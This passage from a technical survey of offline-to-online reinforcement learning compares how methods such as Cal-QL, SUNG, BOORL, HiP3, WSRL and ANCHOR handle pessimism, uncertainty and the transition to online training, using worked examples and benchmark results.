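This reasoning assumes that the log and the new data come from the same environment. Sentenac and colleagues mention earlier work on healthcare in which the two may follow different distributions. If a hospital's records describe a different group of patients, their origin is a reason for caution no matter how many records there are. The D4RL tests can't show whether a source-based rule helps in such cases, because the logs and the new data come from the same simulator. This possible mismatch may well be the best argument for the rule,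 although Zheng and colleagues don't make it.

### Later versions of the rule

Controlled tests from November 2026 support removing a strong penalty from fresh data. In *ANCHOR*, Cho, Im and colleagues (2026) continued training CQL agents on fresh data alone, either with or without the penalty. On all four tasks, the final success rate was as good or better without the penalty. In separate runs with the penalty on, leaving out the logged data often caused a sharp early drop in performance. The exception was a door-opening task on which the agent was already poor. The log and the penalty thus have different effects, and an agent can keep replaying old data without penalising new data, as APL does.

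For agents that no longer have access to the log, however, Cho and colleagues' method keeps a small penalty on fresh data throughout the online phase. It also ties the policy to its pre-trained version early in that phase. In APL's terms, W for fresh data would be a small positive number rather than zero.

*Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) uses a simpler rule. It pre-trains with TD3+BC, then drops the penalty once interaction begins and trains on online experience from then on. The training phase determines the update, so the agent doesn't need to label its samples. *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation* (2025) also states that offline constraints slow learning after the switch, but adds that removing them directly makes performance drop.

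Other research has focused on the mixing probability p. According to *ROAD* (2026), the robotic grasping system QT-Opt gradually raised the share of online data from 1% to 50%, while several later methods fixed it at 50%. *ROAD* adapts the mixture during training because it found that no single sampling strategy works everywhere, which agrees with the uneven effects of p on Walker2d. *Adaptive Replay Buffer for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also adapts the mixture, and aims to favour online data when the log is poor and keep using logged data when they are valuable. Adaptive sampling can reduce a poor log's influence even if the penalty on its samples stays the same.

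Huang, Liu and colleagues kept the 0/1 rule and extended it to artificial data. They trained a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic samples, to generate transitions resembling either the log or the agent's recent experience. Generated transitions made up a third of the training data, and four-fifths of them imitated recent experience. The agent treated each generated transition like the kind of data it imitated. On the twelve robot datasets, this raised APL's total from 972 to 1,081.

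The gain is hard to interpret because the results varied so much between runs. With the extension, APL's average score on the medium-replay data for HalfCheetah rose from 76 (standard deviation 40) to 96 (standard deviation 2). On the random data for Hopper, it fell from 51 (standard deviation 30) to 30 (standard deviation 40). The extension also weakens the original reason for setting W to 0. The reward and next state in a generated transition come from a model rather than the environment, and the model may have errors, yet the agent learns from the transition without a penalty because it resembles fresh data.

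## Setting caution by uncertainty instead of by source

Several methods try to measure how much the agent knows about a state or action, regardless of where a record came from. Some use this measurement to choose which records to replay or which updates to penalise, and others use it to choose which of several policies should act next.

### Replaying the log selectively

In *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2021) began with a small experiment on HalfCheetah. They trained an agent with CQL on the medium dataset, then continued training online without CQL's penalty. When the agent learned only from fresh online records, its average return fell from about 4,500 to below 3,000. When it sampled uniformly from a single buffer of logged and fresh records, it stayed stable but improved slowly, because few of the sampled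 records were fresh.

Their method, OFF2ON, draws each record with a probability proportional to

w(s, a) = density of (s, a) in the fresh data / density of (s, a) in the log

A neural network learns to estimate the ratio of an action's share of the fresh data to its share of the log, using samples of both. Suppose one action makes up 2% of the fresh data and 0.5% of the log, and another makes up 0.1% and 1%. Their ratios are 4 and 0.1, so the agent replays a record of the first action 40 times as often as a record of the second. The agent therefore keeps using logged records that resemble its current behavior and rarely replays the rest.

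OFF2ON's caution comes from the Q-values the agent starts with. In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues paired the same pre-trained policy with either CQL's Q-function or one trained without a penalty. On random data, the two did about equally well. On medium-expert data, which contain a much narrower range of actions, the agent without pessimistic values lost its good policy, and its average return fell to zero at one point. This happened on HalfCheetah, the robot on which greedy updates had otherwise looked safest.

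OFF2ON therefore trains several CQL agents on the log, averages their Q-values, merges their policies into one, and trains the combined agent online with no penalty. If one agent overestimates the value of an unfamiliar action, the others' lower estimates reduce the average. The initial pessimism fades as training on new data updates the old estimates, so nobody has to decide when to remove it.

The replay scheme alone seems to help only sometimes. In the nine-dataset comparison by Guo and colleagues, agents that started from TD3+BC scored a total of 591 with balanced replay and 533 with plain online updates, while agents that started from CQL scored 558 and 556. The ratio also measures resemblance to current behaviour rather than reliability, so an action that the agent has only just begun to take has a high ratio despite having very few records.

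### Penalising only unfamiliar actions

Guo and colleagues' method, SUNG, measures unfamiliarity directly. It trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on the logged states and actions, and continues training it online. The network reconstructs common state-action pairs better than rare ones, and its loss approximates −log p(s, a), where p is the density of the data.

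SUNG uses this number twice. To explore, an agent pre-trained with TD3+BC

1. generates 100 candidate actions close to the one its policy prefers,
2. keeps the ten with the highest Q-values,
3. picks one of the ten at random, favouring the least familiar.

When SUNG is used with CQL, the agent explores optimistically, choosing actions first by unfamiliarity and then by Q-value, because putting the Q-value first can make training diverge. During learning, SUNG ranks the state-action pairs in each batch by familiarity and is pessimistic only about the least familiar few per cent, to which it applies the offline penalty.

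In the commute example, SUNG would place the penalty better than a rule based on the data's origin. One lucky bike ride in the diary made the target for the newcomer's fresh walk to the station too high. Because walking is familiar and riding the bike is not, SUNG would lower the estimate for the bike without penalizing the walk. The lower bike estimate would then correct the target for walking.

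On the nine robot datasets, SUNG beat APL by 706 to 647 with TD3+BC and by 683 to 618 with CQL. In the mazes, where APL with CQL had failed, SUNG scored 416, compared with 156 for APL and 360 for an always-on penalty.

SUNG changes both exploration and the penalty, so not all of this lead comes from the better-placed penalty. When Guo and colleagues removed the exploration rule, performance dropped clearly with TD3+BC but hardly changed with CQL. The CQL result is therefore the better evidence for the penalty rule, but it doesn't show whether the choice of samples matters or only how few are penalised. APL's settings in this comparison penalise at least 90% of samples, while SUNG penalises 5 or 10%. Nobody tested a penalty on a random 5% of samples, which would distinguish the two explanations.

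The measure has two weaknesses. A density is a share of the data, so, like CQL's penalty, it doesn't reflect how many records an action has. SUNG also ranks the samples within each batch, so it always penalises the same percentage of them, even after the agent has learned the task thoroughly.

### A different balance in every state

Data quality can vary within a single log. In the medium-expert data, some states come mostly from expert runs, which the agent should imitate, and others come from weak runs, which it should try to improve on. FamO2O, the method introduced in *Train Once, Get a Family* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), therefore lets the balance between improvement and imitation depend on the state. It builds on algorithms such as IQL, in which a larger β makes the policy follow the Q-values more and imitate the log less.

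During offline training, FamO2O draws β at random and gives it to the policy as an extra input, so one network learns a family of policies from cautious to bold. Online, a second network chooses β for each state. Wang and colleagues prove that for any limit on the policy's average distance from the data, there are separate limits for each state that do at least as well. Each state's limit can be set to the distance that the best policy under the average limit has there. The proof doesn't provide a method for finding better limits.

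For each state, FamO2O chooses the β whose action has the highest Q-value. Unlike the other methods, it never estimates uncertainty. In the earlier example with a common action valued at 1 and a rare action valued at 2, it would pick the largest β, because that makes the rare action most likely. If the 2 came from one lucky record, FamO2O would apply the least caution in the state that needs it most. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this risk and report that it is less of a problem in practice if the range of β excludes extreme values, so most of the protection still comes from a limit fixed in advance.

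FamO2O still raised IQL's total score over fifteen robot and maze datasets from 1,147 to 1,250. It raised the total for AWAC, an older algorithm that also uses weighted imitation, from 773 to 959. The gains came mainly from medium, medium-replay and maze data. On the three medium-expert datasets, which had motivated the method, AWAC's scores fell slightly and IQL improved only on Hopper.

### Acting on one plausible model

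Thompson sampling replaces the choice between a penalty and a bonus with a random draw. The agent keeps a posterior, which is a probability distribution over possible environments given its data. To act, it draws one environment from the posterior and takes the action that would be best there, then updates the posterior with the result. The probability that it takes an action therefore equals the posterior probability that the action is best.

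In the earlier bandit, option A has 100 records that average 0.6 and option B has four that average 0.5. If every reward is 0 or 1 and the agent starts by treating all possible means as equally likely, its posterior probability that B is the better option is 32%.

| Rule | Chance of picking B in the first round | Expected loss in that round |
|---|---|---|
| LCB | 0% | 0.04 |
| Thompson sampling | 32% | 0.07 |
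| UCB | 100% | 0.14 |

If B keeps giving a reward half the time, the chance of picking it falls to about 18% after 20 more tries and to 8% once B also has 100 records. If B is in fact better, new records soon raise its chance. LCB would never detect that B is better, but it has the lowest expected loss in a single round. Thompson sampling does not use the horizon, unlike OTO, whose exploration budget depends on it.

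*Bayesian Design Principles for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, by Hu, Yang and colleagues, argues that this is the right principle for an agent that has logged data and can also interact with the environment. It builds on the two earlier guarantees, which add up uncertainty along the agent's own path for optimism and along the best policy's path for pessimism. A Thompson-sampling agent draws an environment from its beliefs and follows the best policy for it. Under those beliefs, the agent's path and the best policy's path have the same distribution, so both guarantees apply.

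For problems that are linear in d known features, with episodes of H steps, N logged samples and T online steps, Hu and colleagues derive the bound

average regret ≤ c · √(d³H³) · (√(N/C + T) − √(N/C))

up to a logarithmic factor. C measures how well the log covers the best policy, averaged over the environments the agent considers plausible. N/C is then the number of online steps that the log is worth. If it is 10,000, the bracket is 0.005 for the first step and 41 for 10,000 steps, compared with 100 for 10,000 steps without a log. The bound never drops by more than √(N/C), however long the agent continues.

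In the two-option example, C is about 9, so the 104 records are only as useful as about 11 rounds. Almost all the records describe A, and the open question is whether B is better.

### What averaging buys

Hu and colleagues contrast this bound for Thompson sampling with the failures of UCB and LCB. UCB's expected first-step loss can stay constant however long the log is, while the Thompson sampling bound shrinks like √(C/N). LCB's regret can grow in proportion to T, compared with √T for the bound.

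Both failures occur in bandits where the second option appears about once in the log. In the bandit where UCB fails, the first option gives a reward of 2ε, where ε is a small number, and the second gives either 2.1ε or nothing with equal probability. With a probability of at least 18%, the log contains exactly one record of the second option, with a reward of 2.1ε, and UCB picks that option. LCB fails as in the earlier two-option example, because after a single unlucky record it never tries the better option.

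The case against LCB is convincing, but the case against UCB is weaker than it seems. In that bandit, the second option makes up about 1/N of the log. If the agent considers it a serious candidate for the best option, C is proportional to N, so √(C/N) doesn't shrink as N grows either. Thompson sampling would also pick the second option fairly often after one lucky record. Its advantage over UCB arises when the agent has reason to believe that rarely recorded options are poor, since UCB tries them anyway.

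The argument therefore depends on judging an agent by its average regret, with each possible environment weighted by the agent's beliefs. The dilemma remains if the agent is judged by its worst-case regret, because a rarely recorded option may turn out better or worse than the others. Averaging resolves this by weighting each case by its probability, but someone has to supply those probabilities, and the guarantee assumes they are right. OTO's guarantee, by contrast, holds for any set of means. The full statement of the theorem for Thompson sampling also keeps the posterior fixed during interaction, although a learning agent's beliefs change with every observation.

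A simulation with ten options matched the theory. Hu and colleagues drew the options' success rates at random, logged 1,000 uniformly random choices, and then ran the agents for 100,000 rounds. Thompson sampling did as well as LCB early on and as well as UCB in the long run. Agents that switched from LCB to UCB, whether gradually or all at once, had a burst of regret as soon as they became optimistic. The log was balanced, though, so the simulation did not cover the skewed logs on which LCB and UCB differ most.

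### Five agents instead of a posterior

A deep network has no posterior to draw from, so Hu and colleagues approximate one with an ensemble. Their algorithm, BOORL, works as follows.

1. Offline, it trains five TD3+BC agents, each on a random selection of about 90% of the log.
2. Online, each agent proposes an action in the current state and values it with its own Q-function. BOORL picks one proposal with a probability proportional to exp(Q).
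3. All five agents then learn from batches that are half logged and half fresh, using TD3's ordinary updates.

BOORL belongs with the belief-based methods because of how it chooses actions. Its update rule changes with the phase of training, because it drops the imitation term for both logged and fresh samples when interaction begins.

The second step also departs from Thompson sampling. If the five agents were draws from a posterior, BOORL should pick each with equal probability, but weighting by exp(Q) favours the agent with the highest estimate. On the simulated robots, Q-values can run into the hundreds, and a lead of only 5 makes a proposal about 150 times as likely to be chosen. As written, the rule comes close to always choosing the proposal with the highest Q-value.

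On 21 robot and maze benchmark datasets, with 200,000 online steps and five seeds, BOORL improved on its offline scores by a total of 698 points, compared with 392 for Cal-QL, a version of CQL adapted for online training. BOORL started from lower scores on many datasets, which left more room to improve, but its average final score was also higher, at 99 compared with Cal-QL's 82. RLPD, which learns from the log and fresh data without pre-training, reached an average of 93 and did slightly better than BOORL in the mazes.

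An ablation on nine robot datasets suggests where BOORL's gain comes from. BOORL's total score was 900. It fell to 881 without the log during the online phase, and to 722 with the log but only one agent. Nearly half of the drop to 722 came from the random data for Walker2d. The ensemble therefore matters far more than continued access to the log. But an ensemble also steadies learning and varies the data, and Hu and colleagues didn't test five agents with a fixed or uniformly random choice among them. There is therefore little evidence that sampling by belief helps beyond simply having several agents.

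### A pool of policies to choose from

*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents HiP3, an algorithm that waits until the agent has encountered its task to decide how cautious it should be. HiP3 first learns a model of the environment, an ensemble of networks that predict the reward and the next state. It then treats high reward and low model uncertainty as two separate goals, trains policies for many different balances between them, and keeps up to 100 that represent the best available trade-offs. A common alternative is to train a policy on the predicted reward minus λ times the model's uncertainty, which fixes the degree of pessimism in advance.

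Before fine-tuning, HiP3 tries each policy once on the actual task and keeps the best five. A contextual bandit algorithm similar to linear UCB then selects one of the five at every step, using the current state as its features. Only the selected policy learns from that step.

The motivation came from an experiment on fine-tuning single policies. The researchers took the most optimistic and the most pessimistic policy from each of four pools and trained them for 100,000 steps, either on the original task or on a version with stronger gravity, more friction, added noise and a different reward formula.

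| Log | Original task, optimistic | Original task, pessimistic | Changed task, optimistic | Changed task, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah random | 48 | 56 | 58 | 13 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 56 | 86 | 55 | 53 |
| Hopper random | 46 | 101 | 74 | 32 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 79 | 102 | 87 | 38 |
| Mean | 57 | 86 | 68 | 34 |

Pessimistic policies did better on every original task, and optimistic policies did better on every changed task, though only barely on one of them. The "optimistic" policies here mainly pursue predicted reward and get no bonus for uncertainty, so they are greedy by the definitions used so far. The reversal makes sense because low uncertainty marks where the model fits the old environment, and staying there is no longer safe once the environment changes.

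The optimistic policies scored higher on three of the four changed tasks than on the originals, even though the changes should make the tasks harder. The paper doesn't report the spread between runs for this test, so some of the pattern may be due to chance.

On twelve datasets, HiP3 averaged 88.6 on the original tasks and 77.3 on the changed ones, compared with 65.7 and 44.3 for Cal-QL. MBPO, an online algorithm that also learns a model but uses no logged data, scored 71.9 and 59.4, so a good part of HiP3's lead over Cal-QL on the changed tasks may come from learning a model at all. On the original tasks with medium-expert data, HiP3 did worse than Cal-QL, averaging 93 compared with 105.

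Replacing HiP3's pool with a single policy reduced the average on changed tasks from 77.3 to 64.0, not far above MBPO. However, on four changed tasks, a pool of five policies trained with fixed weights on reward and uncertainty averaged only 63, compared with 74 for the single policy and 82 for HiP3. The way HiP3 builds and filters its pool therefore matters at least as much as having one.

Filtering 100 policies by trying each for up to 500 steps can take 50,000 steps, which are not included in the reported 100,000 steps. When HiP3 ranked the policies from logged data instead, its average on the same four tasks fell only from 82 to 78, so the extra steps don't explain most of the lead.

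HiP3 still shows the drop in performance that often follows the start of interaction. On four original tasks, its score fell by an average of 7.9 points before recovering, compared with 3.4 for Cal-QL. On the changed tasks, the drops were 12.7 for HiP3 and 13.4 for Cal-QL. The median run needed 12,000 steps to regain its initial level, and the slowest needed 38,000. The bandit may contribute to these drops because it scores a policy by the immediate reward, so a step that earns a normal reward but leaves the robot off balance still counts in the policy's favour.

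### How far to trust the uncertainty estimates

All these methods depend on identifying where the agent lacks knowledge. Deep networks estimate this poorly, so each method uses a proxy for it.

| Method | Substitute for uncertainty | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| OFF2ON | Resemblance to recent behaviour, plus pessimistic starting values | Which records the agent replays |
| SUNG | Low density in the data | Exploration and the penalty |
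| FamO2O | None, only the Q-value | How closely the policy imitates in each state |
| BOORL | Differences among five agents | Which agent acts |
| HiP3 | Noise predicted by the learned model | Which policies enter the pool |

Bui, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Uncertainty-Aware Diffusion Framework for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish uncertainty caused by noise in the environment, which remains however much data the agent has, from uncertainty caused by a lack of data, which exploration can fix. They explain that the second kind should drive exploration, but most policies either express no uncertainty or learn only the first kind. These policies also tend to be overconfident when the data change, which is when a reliable uncertainty estimate would be most useful.

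HiP3's measure is open to this criticism. Each network in its model predicts a next state and a noise level, and HiP3 uses the highest of these noise levels rather than the disagreement between the networks, which would be a more direct sign of missing data. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* argues that ensembles are better calibrated than the alternatives, but its results also show how much HiP3 depends on the model. Cutting the model's training short lowered HiP3's average on four changed tasks from 82 to 39, and on Hopper from about 98 to 26.

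Disagreement between Q-networks can also be a misleading measure of uncertainty. Guo and colleagues replaced SUNG's density estimate with the gap between two Q-networks, and performance fell on most tasks. They expect a larger ensemble to solve this, but a version with ten networks took 2.4 hours to train instead of 0.7.

BOORL's five agents may agree only because each trains on about 90% of the same log. Suppose the newcomer makes five copies of the travel diary and deletes a random tenth of the entries from each. The single tram trip, which was slowed by a breakdown, has a 0.9⁵, or 59%, chance of surviving in all five copies. If it does, all five copies give 50 minutes for the tram, and the newcomer can't tell from their agreement that the estimate rests on one trip. A proper posterior over the tram's travel time would still be very wide.

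To address this, Bui and colleagues use a Laplace approximation. It treats the trained network's weights as the centre of a bell curve that is wide in directions where the data hardly constrain them. Bui and colleagues report higher returns than other offline-to-online methods on robot, maze and manipulation tasks. But their training objective weights each action by its estimated Q-value, so the uncertainty estimate partly depends on the values it is meant to check.

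Interaction can't correct this kind of false confidence, because the agent avoids the action it underrates. If all five copies of the diary included the breakdown, none would lead the newcomer to try the tram, and the newcomer would settle on the bus, as the greedy one did.

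## The move from offline to online training

When a pessimistically trained agent starts to interact with its environment, its performance often drops before it improves. Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Cal-QL*, compared four offline algorithms on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and place it elsewhere. After offline training, all four scored about half of the maximum. Online, TD3+BC, IQL and AWAC improved slowly. CQL lost what it had learned and needed many samples to recover, which Nakamoto and colleagues call unlearning. In their main results for a task of this kind, CQL still eventually reached 97 out of 100, compared with 81 for IQL and 73 for AWAC.

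### The right order on the wrong scale

Pessimistic training can rank actions correctly but estimate all their values far too low. Suppose a robot can take three actions in some state, and the log contains only the good one.

| Action | True value | CQL's estimate after pre-training | Estimate after one try of the mediocre action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| Mediocre | 40 | 5 | 40 |
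| Bad | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The pre-trained policy takes the good action. Online, it occasionally tries the mediocre action, which returns 40. This is twice the good action's estimate, so the policy switches to the mediocre action and gets 40 less than the good action would give each time it visits this state.

In a bandit, the good action's estimate would rise too, because the agent keeps taking that action at first. This is why LCB stuck to its first choice in the earlier examples. The correction can take much longer when actions lead to different states. If the good action yields its reward only after many steps, its Bellman target depends on later estimates that are also too low, while the mediocre action may end the episode and give its reward of 40 immediately.

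Nakamoto and colleagues recorded Q-values that fit this account. CQL's average estimate was far below the true value at the end of offline training and jumped when interaction began. The policy recovered while the estimates were reaching the right range.

### A floor under the penalty

Cal-QL, short for calibrated Q-learning, changes one line of CQL by adding the maximum in this version of the penalty:

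average of max(Q(s, a), V^μ(s)) over the policy's actions − average of Q(s, a) over the recorded actions

Here V^μ(s) is the value of a reference policy μ, in practice the behaviour policy. Once an estimate falls below V^μ(s), lowering it further no longer reduces the loss. The simplest way to estimate V^μ(s) is to add up the rewards that followed s in the log. Cal-QL adds no settings to tune.

Suppose the recorded runs in the example earned 50 on average, because the behaviour policy took the good action but often made mistakes later. Cal-QL might then estimate the good action at 55 and the two untried ones at 50. When the agent tries the mediocre action, its estimate falls to 40 and the policy does not change. But Cal-QL only protects against switching to actions worth less than the reference level. An action worth 60 would still look better than the good one, and the policy's return would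 drop from 80 to 60.

The guarantee for Cal-QL follows from splitting the regret over K episodes into two sums:

- the value of the best policy minus the agent's highest Q-value
- the agent's highest Q-value minus the true value of its current policy

UCBVI's regret proof uses the same split. Cal-QL uses the CQL penalty to keep the second sum small and the floor to limit the first, which UCBVI limits with bonuses. Calibration is thus a weak form of optimism, because it keeps the estimates above the value of a reference policy rather than the value of the best policy.

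For an idealised version of the algorithm, regret is at most of the order of the smaller of

- C · H√(dK log|F|)
- K · (V* − V^μ) + H√(d_μ K log|F|)

Each episode has H steps, and F is the set of possible Q-functions. The complexity of F is d, or d_μ when uncalibrated functions are excluded. C describes how well the logged data covers the best policy. The first bound has the same form as an earlier guarantee for learning from offline and online data without pessimism or calibration. The second is better when the reference policy is nearly optimal. For example, if d_μ equals d, C is 10, and the reference policy's shortfall V* − V^μ is a twentieth of H√(d log|F|), the second bound is smaller for the first 32,400 episodes.

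Nakamoto and colleagues tested Cal-QL on 11 tasks: four mazes, three kitchen tasks for a robot arm, three tasks for a robotic hand, and the pick-and-place task. All methods in the table below kept the logged data during interaction. Scores are averages on a scale where 100 is the highest possible return, and regret ranges from 0 to 1.

| Method | Before interaction | After interaction | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
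| Cal-QL | 44 | 90 | 0.22 |
| CQL | 42 | 71 | 0.41 |
| IQL | 50 | 69 | 0.38 |
| CQL, then SAC without the penalty | 42 | 29 | 0.69 |
| SAC with the log, no pre-training | – | 23 | 0.86 |

Cal-QL had the best final score on nine tasks. It differed most from CQL when the hand had to turn a pen, with CQL's score falling from 55 to 13 and Cal-QL's rising from 79 to 99. Dropping CQL's penalty at the switch to online training was worse than keeping it, which seems to contradict the later evidence against penalties on fresh data. The later experiments used ten Q-networks and normalised the networks' internal features, which may be why the penalty was unnecessary.

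Cal-QL's floor on value estimates helps most when the offline data is narrow. Nakamoto and colleagues collected data in one maze with a scripted controller that always walked from the same start to the same goal. On this data, CQL's estimates were much too low, and its performance dropped at the switch to online training and never recovered, while Cal-QL improved steadily. With varied data from the same maze, CQL's estimates were already above the reference values almost everywhere, and the two algorithms performed equally well.

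Cal-QL needs recorded episodes that are complete enough to add up their rewards. *SMAC* (2026) uses CQL instead for the medium-replay data of Hopper and Walker2d, where the recordings break off early. A learned estimate of the reference values may be good enough in such cases, since using one made almost no difference on the kitchen tasks. Calibration can't make up for weak offline learning. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025) found that on simulated robots such as Hopper, Cal-QL ended up performing worse than IQL because it had learned less from the log, and that this depended strongly on the log's size.

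### Re-evaluating the policy without the penalty

Cal-QL has to be chosen before offline training starts. In *Optimistic Critic Reconstruction and Constrained Fine-Tuning for General Offline-to-Online RL*, Luo, Xie and colleagues (2024) instead take a policy trained with any offline algorithm and correct its Q-function afterwards.

1. They freeze the policy and train the Q-function on the log again, using the frozen policy's action in the Bellman target and no offline penalty. This is much safer than ordinary training without a penalty, because a frozen policy can't seek out overestimated actions.
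2. They align the Q-function with the policy. The policy's preferred action keeps its value, and every other action gets a ceiling that is lower the less likely the policy is to take it.
3. During interaction, they penalise the policy for moving away from the best version found so far. The size of this penalty adjusts automatically.

In the example, re-evaluation might give the good action its true value of 80, but the log contains no evidence about the other two, and the network might value the mediocre action at 95 and the bad one at 30. For SAC, an action's ceiling is the preferred action's value minus α times the logarithm of how many times likelier the preferred action is. If the policy takes the good, mediocre and bad actions with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and α is 10, the ceilings are 57 for the mediocre action and 35 for the bad one. Capping the network's values at these ceilings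 gives final estimates of 80, 57 and 30.

Luo and colleagues found that without the alignment step, performance fell sharply at the start of fine-tuning and never recovered, with both SAC and TD3. The step is therefore necessary, because realistically scaled Q-values are not enough if the action with the highest value is not the one the policy favors. The repaired Q-function has no bonus, so it is greedy by the definitions used here, although Luo and colleagues call it optimistic.

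Their comparison with Cal-QL is inconclusive. In the smallest AntMaze with varied data, the SAC version rose from 44 to 80 over 200,000 steps and the TD3 version from 38 to 52. Cal-QL started lower but gained more, rising from 24 to 71. A third version, built on the online algorithm PPO, had the highest final score, 86, but also the highest starting score, 56.

### Fine-tuning without the log

All these methods can use the logged data while the agent learns online. In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) studied what happens if the agent discards this data after pre-training, as one might to cut costs. On a kitchen task, the success rates of CQL and IQL fell to nearly zero and stayed there. Cal-QL's success rate dropped and recovered, but hardly rose above its starting level. They call a recoverable drop "unlearning"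 and a lasting loss of the pre-trained skill "forgetting".

To find the cause, they varied the share of logged data in each batch from 25% down to zero. The smaller the share, the worse the Q-function fitted the logged data, even though it fitted the fresh data well. Their estimates for fresh data initially fell, whereas Nakamoto and colleagues had seen CQL's estimates jump.

In the example, the robot takes the good action and arrives in a state slightly different from any in the log. Pessimistic training has left all estimates there at 5, so with no reward yet, the new target for the good action is 5. Its estimate falls from 20 towards 5, and the low value then spreads to earlier states. If the offline penalty is still on, it lowers the estimates for unseen actions further. Zhou and colleagues call this a downward spiral. Cal-QL's floor protects only partly against it, because offline training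 enforces the floor only in states in the log.

Their remedy, Warm-Start RL (WSRL), has three steps.

1. Pre-train a policy and a Q-function, usually with Cal-QL, and discard the log.
2. Let the frozen policy act for 5,000 steps and store what happens.
3. Train with ordinary SAC on this and all later experience, with ten Q-networks, four updates per step and no offline penalty.

The warm-up data show the results of the pre-trained policy's actions before any update changes it. In seven maze, kitchen and robotic-hand tasks, WSRL clearly did better overall than other methods without the log. It also learned at least as fast as methods that kept the log, including Cal-QL and RLPD. Zhou and colleagues ran the competitors with ten Q-networks and four updates per step too, so WSRL's advantage isn't merely due to more computation.

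In ablations, WSRL did much worse or varied widely between runs without the warm-up. Filling the buffer with 5,000 logged transitions was less effective than collecting 5,000 new ones, so the agent seems to need data that match its own policy rather than just more data. Replacing SAC with Cal-QL after the warm-up slowed learning considerably.

WSRL was also tested on a real robot arm that had to insert a block into a frame. The pre-trained policy succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. After 11 minutes of warm-up and 7 minutes of training, it succeeded in all 20. A version of RLPD for real robots, with the same log in its buffer, failed in all 20 trials after 50 minutes. It often moved to positions outside the log and stopped there.

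### Whether to keep the offline Q-function

If the inherited Q-function causes the trouble, an agent could keep its policy but start online training with a new Q-function. Dong, Polonsky and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?*, tested this on six robot-arm tasks. All agents kept the logged data and started from the same policy, which had been trained by imitation. A pre-trained Q-function helped little or not at all compared with a randomly initialised one, and on several tasks it slowed learning.

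Dong and colleagues attribute this to what offline training estimates rather than to pessimism. The agent learns from offline data how good each action is if the pre-trained policy takes over afterwards, but for fine-tuning it needs to know how good each action is under a better policy. The Q-functions for the two policies ranked actions somewhat differently even when the pre-trained policy succeeded almost every time. Searching for better actions during offline training did not remove this difference. Making the warm-up more varied, by training several policies on the same data and letting each collect experience, gave results 1.26 times as good as pre-training the Q-function.

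*Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also pre-trains only the policy. It then trains a new Q-function on the log for about 0.5% of all training steps before interaction begins. This matched or improved on conventional pre-training with four algorithms. With one of them, the success rate on a puzzle task rose from less than 0.4 to about 0.7.

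These results come only from manipulation tasks, and the agents could still use the log to learn a new Q-function. In WSRL's ablations, a pre-trained Q-function made little difference on some tasks but clearly sped up learning in the mazes. Zhou and colleagues suspect this is because the maze data cover many more states and actions. An offline Q-function may therefore be worth keeping only if the log covers a wide range of states and actions.

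### Protecting the better source

WSRL starts online training from the pre-trained policy and discards the offline data, while RLPD uses the offline data without a pre-trained policy. WSRL does much better on a large maze, but RLPD does much better when a robotic hand has to move a ball to a target. In *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Ni and colleagues (2025) explain such reversals with the rule that an agent should protect whichever performs better, the pre-trained policy or the behaviour recorded in the offline data. They measure the policy by its average return at the start of online interaction and the data by the average return of its episodes.

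They tested the rule in 63 settings, combining 21 datasets with three pre-training algorithms, and ran each method with ten seeds. To protect the policy, they used either a warm-up like WSRL's or the offline penalty on fresh data. To protect the data, they drew half of each batch from the offline data, using either the pre-trained networks or newly initialised ones. They then compared the better policy-protecting method with the better data-protecting method.

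| Pre-trained policy compared with the log | Settings | Protecting the policy was better | No clear difference | Protecting the data was better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 32 | 24 | 6 | 2 |
| Similar | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Worse | 23 | 1 | 3 | 19 |

The prediction held in 45 settings, or 71%, and the opposite happened in only three. By comparison, always protecting the policy would have been right in 27 settings, and always protecting the data in 25. The rule did badly in the eight settings where the policy and the data were about equally good, but in six of them the choice changed final performance by less than 0.1.

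The rule was right in 71% of cases, but two limitations make it less useful in practice. It picks a pair of methods, so users still have to find out which of the two is better. It also relies on average return, which can undervalue a log with a few excellent runs and many failures. Li, Ni and colleagues acknowledge that coverage may matter too, but none of the alternative measures they tried predicted the results better. Classifying the settings by learned Q-values, for example, was right in only 51% of cases.

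In most settings, the agent had a pre-trained policy or a log worth preserving, but a pessimistic update was not the best way to preserve it. When the policy was better than the log, a warm-up followed by ordinary online updates beat the offline penalty in 27 of 32 settings. The penalty did better only when the policy was already close to optimal. When the log was better, replaying it with the penalty generally did worse than replaying it without the penalty.

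### Keeping the policy near its starting point

Cho and colleagues' controlled tests of CQL supported removing a strong penalty from fresh data, but they doubt that a warm-up is enough without the logged data. In their experiments, changing the warm-up's length, the number of updates per step or the strength of Cal-QL's penalty did not reliably prevent an early collapse. Directly penalising changes to the Q-function slowed those changes, but the policy still collapsed.

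Their method, ANCHOR, therefore restrains the policy. It maximises

average Q-value of the policy's actions − β · KL(current policy, pre-trained policy)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ. The weight β falls in a straight line to zero over the first 40,000 to 160,000 steps.

For a fixed β, the ideal policy takes each action with a probability proportional to its pre-trained probability times exp(Q/β). In the example, the mediocre action's estimate jumps to 40 while the good action's is still 20. At that point, with pre-trained probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1% and β = 20, the policy still takes the good action 78% of the time, which gives that action's estimate time to catch up. With β = 5, it takes the mediocre action 85% of the time.

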